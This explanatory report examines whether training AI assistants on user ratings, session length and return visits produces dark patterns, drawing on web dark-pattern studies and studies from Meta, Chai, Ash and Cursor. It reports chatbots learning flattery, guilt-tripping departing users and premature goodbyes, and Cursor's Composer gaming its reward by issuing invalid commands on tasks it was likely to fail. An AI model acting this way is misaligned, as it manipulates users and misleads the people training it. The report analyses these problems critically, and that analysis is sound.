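# Engagement and retention metrics as a training signal: do AI assistants trained on user feedback end up with dark patterns?

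## Dark patterns, product metrics and how assistants are trained

Dark patterns are website and app designs that trick or pressure people into doing things they would not otherwise choose to do, such as making a purchase or subscribing. Some sites ended up with them as their owners adjusted pages to increase sales, sign-ups and return visits. Companies can train AI assistants such as ChatGPT on similar metrics (thumbs-up ratings, length of use, return visits), and the question is whether those assistants then learn to trick or pressure their users too.

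### What a dark pattern is

The term "dark pattern" comes from Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer who registered darkpatterns.org in July 2010 to name and shame companies with deceptive interfaces. He defined it as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things". *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) uses a wider definition that includes any interface choice that benefits an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make with full information and real alternatives. Only Brignull's definition requires intent, a difference that becomes important when a training process takes the designer's place.

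Three examples show how dark patterns work. The Sportsman's Guide, an American retailer, let shoppers join its discount club online believing they could cancel at any time. Only the terms of service, a PDF file, disclosed that they had to phone customer service to cancel. Cellular Outfitter, which sells phone accessories, ticked boxes in advance for extras such as a USB charger, so shoppers who overlooked the box bought the charger. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, a 2018 collection by Gray, Kou and colleagues of examples mostly from social media and designers' blogs, includes a newsletter invitation from the recipe site Delish. The option for declining was "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight".

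An alert visitor can get past all three, but on a site with millions of visitors, tricking even a small share of them is worth a lot of money.

Companies also seek people's time and attention, as well as their money. Gray and colleagues sorted their 118 examples into five strategies, one of which, nagging, often has this aim. When an Uber driver tried to stop work for the day, the app prompted the driver to continue towards an earnings goal that Uber had set arbitrarily. Of the 118 examples, this is probably the closest to the chatbot people fear, one that discourages users from ending a conversation.

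### Conversion, retention and the A/B test

Product teams rely on a few metrics to make decisions. Conversion is the share of visitors who do what the company wants, such as buying something or leaving an email address. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured for instance in minutes per session. A company can measure all of these automatically, but not whether users regret what they did.

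To choose between two designs, a team runs an A/B test. It shows each design to a different, randomly chosen group of users, then compares the groups on the chosen metrics. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the design.

Suppose a shop offers a discount in exchange for an email address and tests two labels for the button that declines. Version A says "No thanks". Version B says "No thanks, I hate saving money", which Mathur and colleagues found on a real site. Each version is shown to 100,000 visitors, and 4,000 people leave an address with A and 4,600 with B (these numbers are invented). The gap of 0.6 percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 0.09 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and B wins. The 600 extra people may have taken a second look at the offer and liked it, or they may have felt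 embarrassed to decline, and the count would be the same in both cases.

If the team runs fifty such tests and keeps whichever version scores best each time, the page can fill up with tricks although nobody on the team set out to deceive anyone. The copywriter who came up with version B may have meant it as a joke, and a colleague may have turned the cancellation link grey because the page looked tidier. Dark patterns are interesting for people who train AI because selecting on a metric can produce a manipulative result that no one intended.

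This way of working owes a lot to "growth hacking", in which people trained in design, programming and marketing combine those skills to get a product adopted fast. The best-known early case is Hotmail, which in 1996 added an advertisement for its free email service to the bottom of every message its users sent. A later and less innocent example is LinkedIn, which mailed invitations to the contacts in its members' address books from 2011 to 2014 and settled a class action over the practice. As growth ran out, companies used the same methods on their existing users to get more revenue from each.

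Companies drew on psychology research showing that people tend to follow the crowd and stick with whatever option is preselected. They used A/B tests to work out details the research didn't cover, such as how to word a button or how long a fake countdown should be to hurry shoppers without alarming them. Each test took a few lines of code. Some companies tested very small differences. Douglas Bowman, formerly a leading visual designer at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there couldn't decide between two blues, so it was testing 41 shades.

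Some of the harm from a bad design shows up too late for a test to catch. If a search engine shrinks the label that marks a result as an advertisement, clicks on advertisements rise at once, but the loss of trust among people who feel tricked may take months. Google made its advertisements harder to tell apart from ordinary results, then reversed the change after a public backlash. It is sensible to track retention alongside clicks, since people who feel cheated tend to leave. This helps with misleading labels but not with the phone call at the Sportsman's Guide, because subscribers who cannot find out how to cancel are counted as retained.

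Gray and colleagues describe the same problem from the designers' side. They note that some dark patterns do well in usability tests at the expense of the user's freedom to choose, and that others do well when judged by shareholders' criteria. They also argue that pressure inside companies puts profitability ahead of other aims, so the result is rarely the work of one designer alone. Practitioners usually separate dark patterns, where they assume malice, from "anti-patterns", which they attribute to lack of skill. A trick that won an A/B test fits neither category well. Gray and colleagues studied finished screens and what people had written about them, and did not watch any team at work, so their claims about motives are informed inference.

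### How common the tricks are, and how well they work

The best count of dark patterns comes from the crawl by Mathur and colleagues. They used an automatic classifier to pick out the shops from a list of about 361,000 popular websites, then kept those in English. A program visited these shops as a customer would. It opened product pages, chose a size or colour, put the item in the cart and went on towards the checkout, without buying. It collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops. The researchers split the text of these pages into some 13 million fragments, removed duplicates, grouped similar fragments by computer and went through the groups by hand.

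They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 per cent of the shops. Low-stock messages ("only 3 left") were by far the most frequent type, with 632 instances, followed by countdown timers with 393, notices about what other customers were doing with 313, and opt-outs worded to shame the user with 169. Hard-to-cancel subscriptions appeared 31 times, and items slipped into the cart 7 times. More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns.

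Mathur and colleagues call the 11 per cent figure a lower bound, with good reason. Their program analysed only text, so it missed most tricks of colour and layout, and it did not cover what happens after a purchase. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on only 66. But the figure could also be too high, because it includes messages that may be true, such as a shop's notice that only three coats are left when that is the case.

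The researchers also looked for outright falsehoods. They checked patterns that change over time, such as timers and stock counts, every four hours for five days, and found 157 timers on 140 sites that ran out or reset while the offer stayed open. Including other cases, such as invented recent purchases, the total came to 183 sites with deceptive patterns, or 1.6 per cent of the shops. This figure is much lower than the headline figure but much more reliable.

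Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that sold ready-made notices about other customers' activity, and found their code on 1,066 of the shops. Two of the 22 advertised that their product could generate fake orders. Because shops can buy these notices ready-made, finding one on a page is not evidence that the shop's own A/B tests led to it. The vendor may have refined the notice through testing, or the shop may have tested it after installing it.

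The prevalence of dark patterns implies that they are effective but does not prove it, as the Chicago law professor Strahilevitz (2022) points out in a set of slides, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Most of the proof is in an earlier paper of the same name by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), who ran experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census.

In their first experiment, participants spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and were then offered identity-theft protection, believing that their own money was at stake. A control group could accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns: a preselected "recommended" button for accepting, no plain button for declining, and a follow-up screen where people could refuse only by selecting a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version,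 in which people who still refused also had to sit through several timed screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, an article about the research, adds that nobody paid and that the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

In the control group, 11.3 per cent signed up. Mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8 per cent and aggressive ones to 41.9 per cent, which is 3.7 times the control rate (the law school's article gives "more than four times", a slight overstatement). Because participants were assigned to groups at random, about 30 in every 100 in the aggressive group signed up because of the design rather than because they wanted the product.

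A product team that ran these three versions and looked only at sign-ups would ship the aggressive one. If the team also tracked complaints it might think again, because the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. The mild version did not, and it still more than doubled sign-ups. That seems to me<br>

the more troubling result, since a trick that annoys nobody gives the company no reason to remove it. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version.

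A second experiment tested the tricks one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not raise sign-ups. Yet countdown timers were the second most common type in the crawl of shopping sites. Both findings can be right, since subscribing to a dubious service is different from buying a discounted mattress, but they are a reason not to assume that a trick is common because it worked better than others in a fair test.

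Neither study shows how often metric-driven design ends in a dark pattern. The crawl recorded what was on the page but not how it got there, and in the experiments the researchers wrote the tricks themselves. Estimating the rate would require companies' internal records of how many A/B tests they ran, how many included a manipulative version, how often that version won, and how often someone refused to ship it after it won. The evidence does support the claim that a manipulative version, if included, has a good chance of winning a test judged only on sign-ups.

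### How an assistant learns its behaviour

An assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a given text. It writes by picking one token after another. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

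Developers therefore fine-tune the model on requests paired with good replies, written by people or by other models. This uses the same next-token training on a much smaller dataset. The model learns to imitate the style of a helpful reply, but at this stage nobody grades the answers it produces itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is graded with a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. In one common version, the model writes several responses to the same request. If four responses receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, and training makes the 0.9 response more likely and the 0.2 and 0.4 responses less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the model's behavior has shifted towards whatever was rewarded, including behavior that nobody anticipated.

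For some tasks, a computer can calculate the reward, for example by running code and checking whether it passes tests. A computer can't check advice on whether to lend money to a brother in this way, so developers rely on human judgement. People compare two answers and pick the better one. They can't do this for every response in a long training run, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

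Reinforcement learning resembles A/B testing in that both produce variants, score them and keep those that score well. But in A/B testing the web team writes the variants, and someone writing an opt-out label like "I hate saving money" may feel uneasy about it. In reinforcement learning the model generates the variants, far more of them than any staff could read. An assistant can also fit its answer to the person it is talking to, whereas a pop-up has the same wording for every visitor.

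Much then depends on who judges the answers. Paid raters work from written guidelines, which may tell them to prefer an accurate answer to a pleasant one, and the company can check their work against those guidelines. But raters are often short of time, may lack the expertise to spot an error stated confidently, and don't have to live with the consequences of the advice they rate.

Ordinary users bring real problems and know far better than raters what they were trying to get done. They are numerous, cost the company almost nothing, and can supply data that no rater could, such as how long they stayed and whether they came back the next day. But they follow no guidelines, and those who press a thumbs-up button may differ from those who don't. They are also judging answers about their own plans, writing and quarrels, so an answer that pleases them can earn a good rating whether or not it serves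 them. Like the shopper in the A/B test, and unlike the rater, the user is both the person whose reaction supplies the score and the person a trick would work on.

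## How ratings, session length and return visits become a training signal

A company that wants to train an assistant on its users' reactions has several signals to choose from. These are the main ones:

| Signal | What it records | Who supplies it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or heart | A reaction to one answer | The few users who press the button | Within minutes |
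| Choice between two answers | Which of two answers to the same message someone prefers | Users who see both, or paid raters | At once |
| Conversation length | How many messages the user sends, or how long they stay | Every user | When the conversation ends |
| Return visit | Whether the user comes back within a set time | Every user | Days or weeks later |

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can mark a message with a heart, but only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and often come as the user is saying goodbye. A missing heart is weak evidence that an answer was bad. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats feedback such as copying an answer as depending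 on both whether the user liked it and whether they bothered to act. A user who liked the answer but moved on looks the same in the data as one who disliked it.

Asking users for ratings brings in more data but not much more information. The companion app Chai asks users to rate 5 per cent of its chatbots' responses from one to four stars, and 84 per cent of the ratings are four stars (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*).

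A choice between two answers is more informative, because the user and the topic are the same for both. It is still noisy on matters of taste. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta had three annotators pick the more engaging of two replies. Training a reward model on these choices raised its accuracy in predicting a single annotator's pick only from 59 to 60 per cent at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67 to 71 per cent.

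Companies can record conversation length and return visits without asking users to rate anything. But someone may send twenty messages because they are enjoying the conversation or because the earlier answers were wrong. Companies usually want to raise retention most, but it is slow and expensive to measure. A test of thirty-day retention takes thirty days, and each group of users has to keep the same chatbot throughout.

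Researchers are looking for further signals in what people do between and after messages. *WildReward* (2026) grades the user's next message, so an enthusiastic follow-up question counts in the answer's favour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze, which predicted preferences better than the length of the answer did. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from purchases, returned goods and cancelled bookings, arguing that people may politely thank a useless assistant but won't buy what it recommends. Nobody has yet shown that this works over long periods. Dark patterns in shops also produce purchases, so training would have to rely mainly on returns and cancellations to detect manipulation, and these are a useful signal only where cancelling is easy.

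### From ratings to a reward

To train on hearts, Han and colleagues first needed a model that could predict them. They took a million examples from Meta AI, 100,000 of them with a heart. Hearts are much rarer in normal use, where a model that never predicted one would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

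The reward model uses the conversation and the answer to calculate a probability p that the user will leave a heart. Its error is −log p if the user did and −log(1 − p) if not. For an answer that got a heart, a prediction of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error, and afterwards the model can score answers that no user has seen.

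Choices between two answers need a different formula, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score, and the probability that people prefer A to B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

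Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the assistant without a reward model, directly on single answers marked good or bad, such as those rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO keeps a frozen copy of the original model. For each rated answer, the training program divides the answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the frozen copy, then takes the logarithm to get r. If training has made the answer twice as likely, r is 0.69. The program also calculates a reference point, z₀, for how far the model has drifted overall. It pairs each request in the batch with an answer to a different request, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average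 with zero.

The value of a thumbs-up answer is then σ(β(r − z₀)) and that of a thumbs-down answer is σ(β(z₀ − r)), where the constant β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training changes the parameters to increase the total value. This makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely relative to the overall drift, so making every sort of answer more likely at once does not increase the total.

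Giving the rarer rating more weight corrects for lopsided data. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs paired answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples.

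KTO therefore makes easily collected, unpaired ratings usable. It also has some protection against randomly mislabelled answers, because examples far from the reference point hardly affect the parameters. But if most users give flattery a thumbs-up, the labels correctly record what users like, so this protection doesn't apply and KTO will make flattery more likely. We can't tell from the KTO experiments how often this happens in practice, because they used research datasets rather than ratings from a live product.

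### Picking the best of several drafts

A reward model can also change what users see without further training the chatbot. The chatbot writes several drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues did this at Chai, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

They assumed that dull replies end conversations, so they labeled the last two replies in each conversation 0 and all earlier ones 1. This is a crude way to measure how much each reply helped prolong the conversation, since two good replies get a 0 if the user leaves to eat dinner. Over millions of conversations, these errors largely average out. In another version, they labeled a reply 0 if the user had pressed the button for a new one.

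The reward model picked the best of four drafts, and Irvine and colleagues followed groups of new users for thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to a chatbot without a reward model. The version that lengthened conversations most did least for retention, so the two metrics can rank versions differently even on an entertainment app.

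The paper is a rough draft, with "X%" in place of some results. Its abstract gives a rise of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, but the largest rise in its tables is 51 per cent. The retention figures are more trustworthy because they come from a randomised comparison. Irvine and colleagues report no harmful side effects, but they measured only length, retries, star ratings and retention, so they would have missed most of the harms one might worry about.

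Choosing among even four drafts can substantially change which replies users see. Suppose a chatbot's drafts are flattering one time in ten and candid otherwise. If the reward model always scores flattery higher than candour, the user gets flattery whenever at least one of the four drafts is flattering, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent of the time. With sixteen drafts, it happens 81 per cent of the time.

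### Crediting one answer with a visit next week

Return visits are harder to use as a training signal. Whether a user came back is a single yes or no that arrives days later and covers dozens of answers, and people return or stay away for many reasons unrelated to those answers.

Developers can deal with this by training a value model. They label each answer in their logs with what happened later, for instance 1 if the user returned within seven days and 0 if not, and train the model to predict that label from the conversation up to and including the answer. The model can then be used to compare two possible answers to a new message. If it predicts a 42 per cent chance of a return after a warm answer and 40 per cent after a brisk one, the warm answer gets two percentage points more credit, and developers don't have to wait to see whether the user returns.

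Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, built a value model for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The model makes 39 predictions, including whether the user will return within one, three or seven days. The return predictions were little use for choosing between answers, because a single answer hardly changes the odds of a visit next week. So the researchers added predictions about the next few messages, such as whether the user will agree, say thanks, report an insight or complain. In simulated conversations, picking answers by a sum of 26 predictions raised expected retention about twice as much as picking by the return predictions alone.

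They then trained the chatbot to prefer high-scoring answers and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users per group. The share of users who came back within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. Sessions became 19 per cent shorter, and total time in conversation didn't change measurably. Users expressed more positive feelings, reported more insights and agreed with the chatbot a little more often.

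In the simulations, a reward for user agreement alone achieved 95 per cent of the gain in predicted retention. Under that reward, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. They considered such rewards too risky to test on vulnerable people, so the finding depends on simulated users and a second model's predictions of who would return.

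### How the weights decide between candour and flattery

Developers usually combine user feedback with other rewards, such as those for accuracy or safety, and give each a weight. These rewards can conflict with one another.

Reinforcement learning of this kind typically maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the model's answers. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. For that to hold, reward − β × log(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the result, which Ethayarajh and colleagues also use:

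new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from where it started. If β is small, slight differences in reward cause big shifts. When one answer's reward is higher than another's by exactly β, training multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose someone shows the hypothetical chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot is still candid nine times out of ten. Trained raters supply the primary reward, which is 1.0 for the candid answer and 0.4 for the flattering one. The user-feedback reward is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. β is 0.1, and the weights on the two rewards add up to 1.

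| Weight on user feedback | Total reward, candid | Total reward, flattering | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 45% |

In the last row, flattery gets 0.1 × e⁸ and candour 0.9 × e⁶. Dividing both by e⁶ leaves 0.74 and 0.9, so flattery's share of the total is 45 per cent.

With a weight of 0.2 on user feedback, the model ends up more candid than it began, and at 0.4 only 1.5 per cent of its answers are flattering. Each further 0.1 of weight multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7, so at 0.8 almost half the answers are flattering. Halving β at that point would raise the share to 86 per cent. A developer who tried only 0.2 and 0.4 would miss this rise and conclude that user feedback was harmless. The formula gives the result of perfect training, which real runs don't reach, but the steep rise in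 flattery is a reason to test several weights before choosing one.

Han and colleagues varied the weight on predicted hearts and tested the effect with real users. They trained three versions of a model for Meta AI, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each reward applied to its own set of requests, so this was not quite a weighted sum for every answer. Each version then answered at least a million messages. Compared with the version that had no weight on hearts, the heart rate rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. Hearts are so rare that the larger increase comes to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 16 per cent at 0.3.

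The models trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.7 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent. In the training data, such messages were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and tended to mark down justified refusals.

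Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward favoured endings and the model learned to say goodbye too early. This is the opposite of the clingy behaviour people fear from chatbots. A reward for conversation length would have penalised every goodbye.

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's chatbot characters, later decided against using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as direct rewards. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores wordy answers above questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so rewarding predicted thumbs-ups encourages flattery. OpenAI had a similar problem after it added ratings to the training of GPT-4o. The Meta team used the two predictions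 only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. Its main reward still came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging.

### Feedback from people who need the code to work

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on signals that track usefulness more closely. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. Training therefore favours a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Without the penalty for rejected suggestions, the model would have learned to interrupt all the time.

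Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. The method requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can compute the next one. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

Cursor releases a new version of Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test in which edits from the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.3 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because the code has to run and the programmer has to keep working with it.

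Even so, Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. At another point, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

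Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. This is convincing for a missing code edit, which users can notice when their program fails, but less so for an overgenerous opinion of a business plan, where no such failure alerts them.

*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns daily from which suggestions people click. In a thirty-day test, it raised orders by 10.3 per cent and seven-day retention by 3.7 per cent. The researchers attribute these gains to more relevant suggestions. They may be right, but orders would also rise if the suggestions tempted people into buying things they later regretted.

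### Choosing which model to release

User metrics can shape an assistant even if no user data enters its training. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models whose rates of flattering answers vary by accident around a mean of 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer A/B tests all ten and releases the one with the best retention. If flattery brings people back and the candidates are otherwise alike, the released model will be the most flattering one, with a rate of about 13 per cent on average. If each later round starts from the previous release and its ten candidates vary in the same way, the fifth release will flatter about 25 per cent of the time.

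This repeats the web team's series of A/B tests, with whole models in place of button labels. The drift would be slower than in the invented example, because real tests are noisier and real candidates differ in many other ways. A company might also choose between finished models only a few times a year, whereas Han and colleagues' training run took around 10,000 steps. But someone who inspects the training data and the reward will find nothing wrong with either.

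Developers can also use a reward model to choose which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, which Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that would get fewer hearts.

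Nie and colleagues combined selection with training on user data. Between July 2024 and April 2025 they deployed eight new versions of Meta's character model on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4 per cent in how much they used them. The team also used A/B tests to help choose training methods, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised regular use by 1.5 per cent in a test.

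Version 12 was the exception. The reward model for user traffic scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 71 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65, but the amount of use fell by 2.9 per cent among real users. The model had also started to overuse emoji. The team adjusted its data and now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a sign that training has gone too far. The drop in engagement helped expose the fault in version 12, but a version that raised engagement by flattering users would have passed the same test. The main metrics the team lists for monitoring replies include emoji, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not flattery.

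## When a learned behaviour counts as a dark pattern

Someone had to write opt-out text such as "No thanks, I hate saving money" before it could win an A/B test. But when a companion chatbot answers "I have to go" with "You're leaving already?", nobody at the company may have written the line, asked for it or known about it, so whether it can still be a dark pattern depends on the definition.

### Intent and effect

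Some definitions, such as Brignull's, reserve the term for interfaces that somebody made to trick people. Luguri and Strahilevitz likewise wrote of designers who "knowingly confuse users". Such definitions often exclude a trained model's behaviour because nobody intended it to trick people. The training program has no aims, and a product manager who decided to reward long conversations may never have imagined a chatbot that acts hurt when people leave. The definitions do cover a company that puts "plead with the user to stay" in the chatbot's standing instructions, but outsiders can rarely see those instructions.

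A test of intent also misses designs that their makers consider normal. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) cites privacy research in which practitioners tend to justify harmful designs as standard industry practice. It suggests that developers of companion chatbots may see humanlike cues the same way.

Other definitions go by the effect on the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a 2021 definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer that covers any interface that changes people's options, or the information they get, to benefit the designer at the expense of users' welfare, whatever the designer intended. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models, covering manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards beliefs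 or actions they might not otherwise adopt. On this view, the chatbot's sulking counts as a dark pattern if it changes what users do at their expense. Finding out what they would have done without the sulking is difficult and usually takes an experiment.

The law in California and the European Union leans towards judging by effect rather than intent. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) states that dark patterns "are about effect, not intent", although that guidance concerns privacy choices such as cookie banners. The EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but despite the word "purposefully", the ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the Commission's draft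 guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. The ban applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely, so most of the behaviour discussed below would probably fall outside it.

### Accidents, and what the company knew

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that chatbot flattery is a dark pattern, like subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. He was writing about the 2025 update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. Training rewards responses that earn a thumbs-up, as flattery does, and a user who enjoys constant praise spends more time talking to the model.

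Some readers objected that nobody at the AI companies had intended sycophancy, so it was an emergent behaviour and not a dark pattern. Goedecke replied that it is largely deliberate, because companies want good benchmark scores and high retention. The incentives he describes make this claim about motives plausible but don't prove it. He also argued that dark patterns can be accidental. If the unsubscribe button on his own app broke, users wouldn't care whether he had broken it on purpose.

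The button example shows that the harm is the same, but most people would still call a broken button a bug. A stronger argument is that the accidents that survive tend to favour the company, unlike ordinary faults. A broken "subscribe" button gets fixed quickly because it cuts revenue, while a broken "unsubscribe" button can go unfixed because it shows up in the company's metrics as better retention. Similarly, training on ratings tends to remove a model's rude habits and keep its flattering ones.

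A middle position holds a company responsible once it knows about the effect and ships the product anyway. California's privacy rule comes close to this. In the text given in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, intent is a factor but not decisive, and the rule also addresses a business that did not intend the effect but "knows of and does not remedy" it. A company that reads complaints about guilt-tripping and releases the next version unchanged has chosen to keep the behaviour. The weakness of this position is that a company can avoid responsibility by never testing how its chatbot handles goodbyes, so a fair version would also hold companies responsible for effects that routine testing would have found.

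A dark-pattern outcome is behaviour, designed or learned in training, that raises a company's metric by working against the user's considered interest. Whether the company deserves blame is a separate question that depends on what it intended, what it knew and how carefully it checked.

### Three tests

Three questions help to identify a dark-pattern outcome:

- **Metric:** does the behaviour raise a number the company cares about, compared with the same assistant without it?
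- **Judgement:** does it work by misleading users or by getting round their judgement, for instance through guilt?
- **Endorsement:** would users still want it if someone explained what it does and why it is there?

A dark-pattern outcome gets a yes, a yes and a no.

Honest persuasion is not a dark pattern, because it works through the user's own judgement. An assistant that argues hard for seeing a doctor about a lump may change the user's mind, but it does so with reasons the user can check. Warmth usually isn't a dark pattern either. Kind words to someone whose dog has died may lead that person to return the next day, but few people would object if they learned this.

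A plain error, such as getting a train's departure time wrong, isn't a dark pattern. It misleads users and nobody endorses it, but it doesn't systematically raise a metric or benefit the assistant's maker. A confident guess does count if training produced it because users reward a confident tone.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, only partly overlaps with dark-pattern outcomes. Excessive flattery that annoys users and lowers ratings is a fault, but it isn't a dark-pattern outcome because it doesn't benefit the company. Guilt-tripping can be a dark-pattern outcome even when it involves no flattery.

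The answer on the metric can depend on which one the company watches, since conversation length and retention ranked the versions at Chai differently.

### What the catalogues contain

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, May 2026) lists 37 patterns. The researchers wrote it for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. They collected dark patterns from research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples.

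The report groups the patterns into five areas. The first is exploitation of data and memory, as when Meta AI promised a tester that it would never repeat a secret. The second is misleading information, such as a chatbot's claim that it never hallucinates. The third is tactics that prolong use, such as Replika's rewards for logging in on consecutive days. The fourth is false emotional connection, as when companions claim to have watched a film and discuss what they liked. The fifth is pressure to spend money, as when Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require an upgrade.

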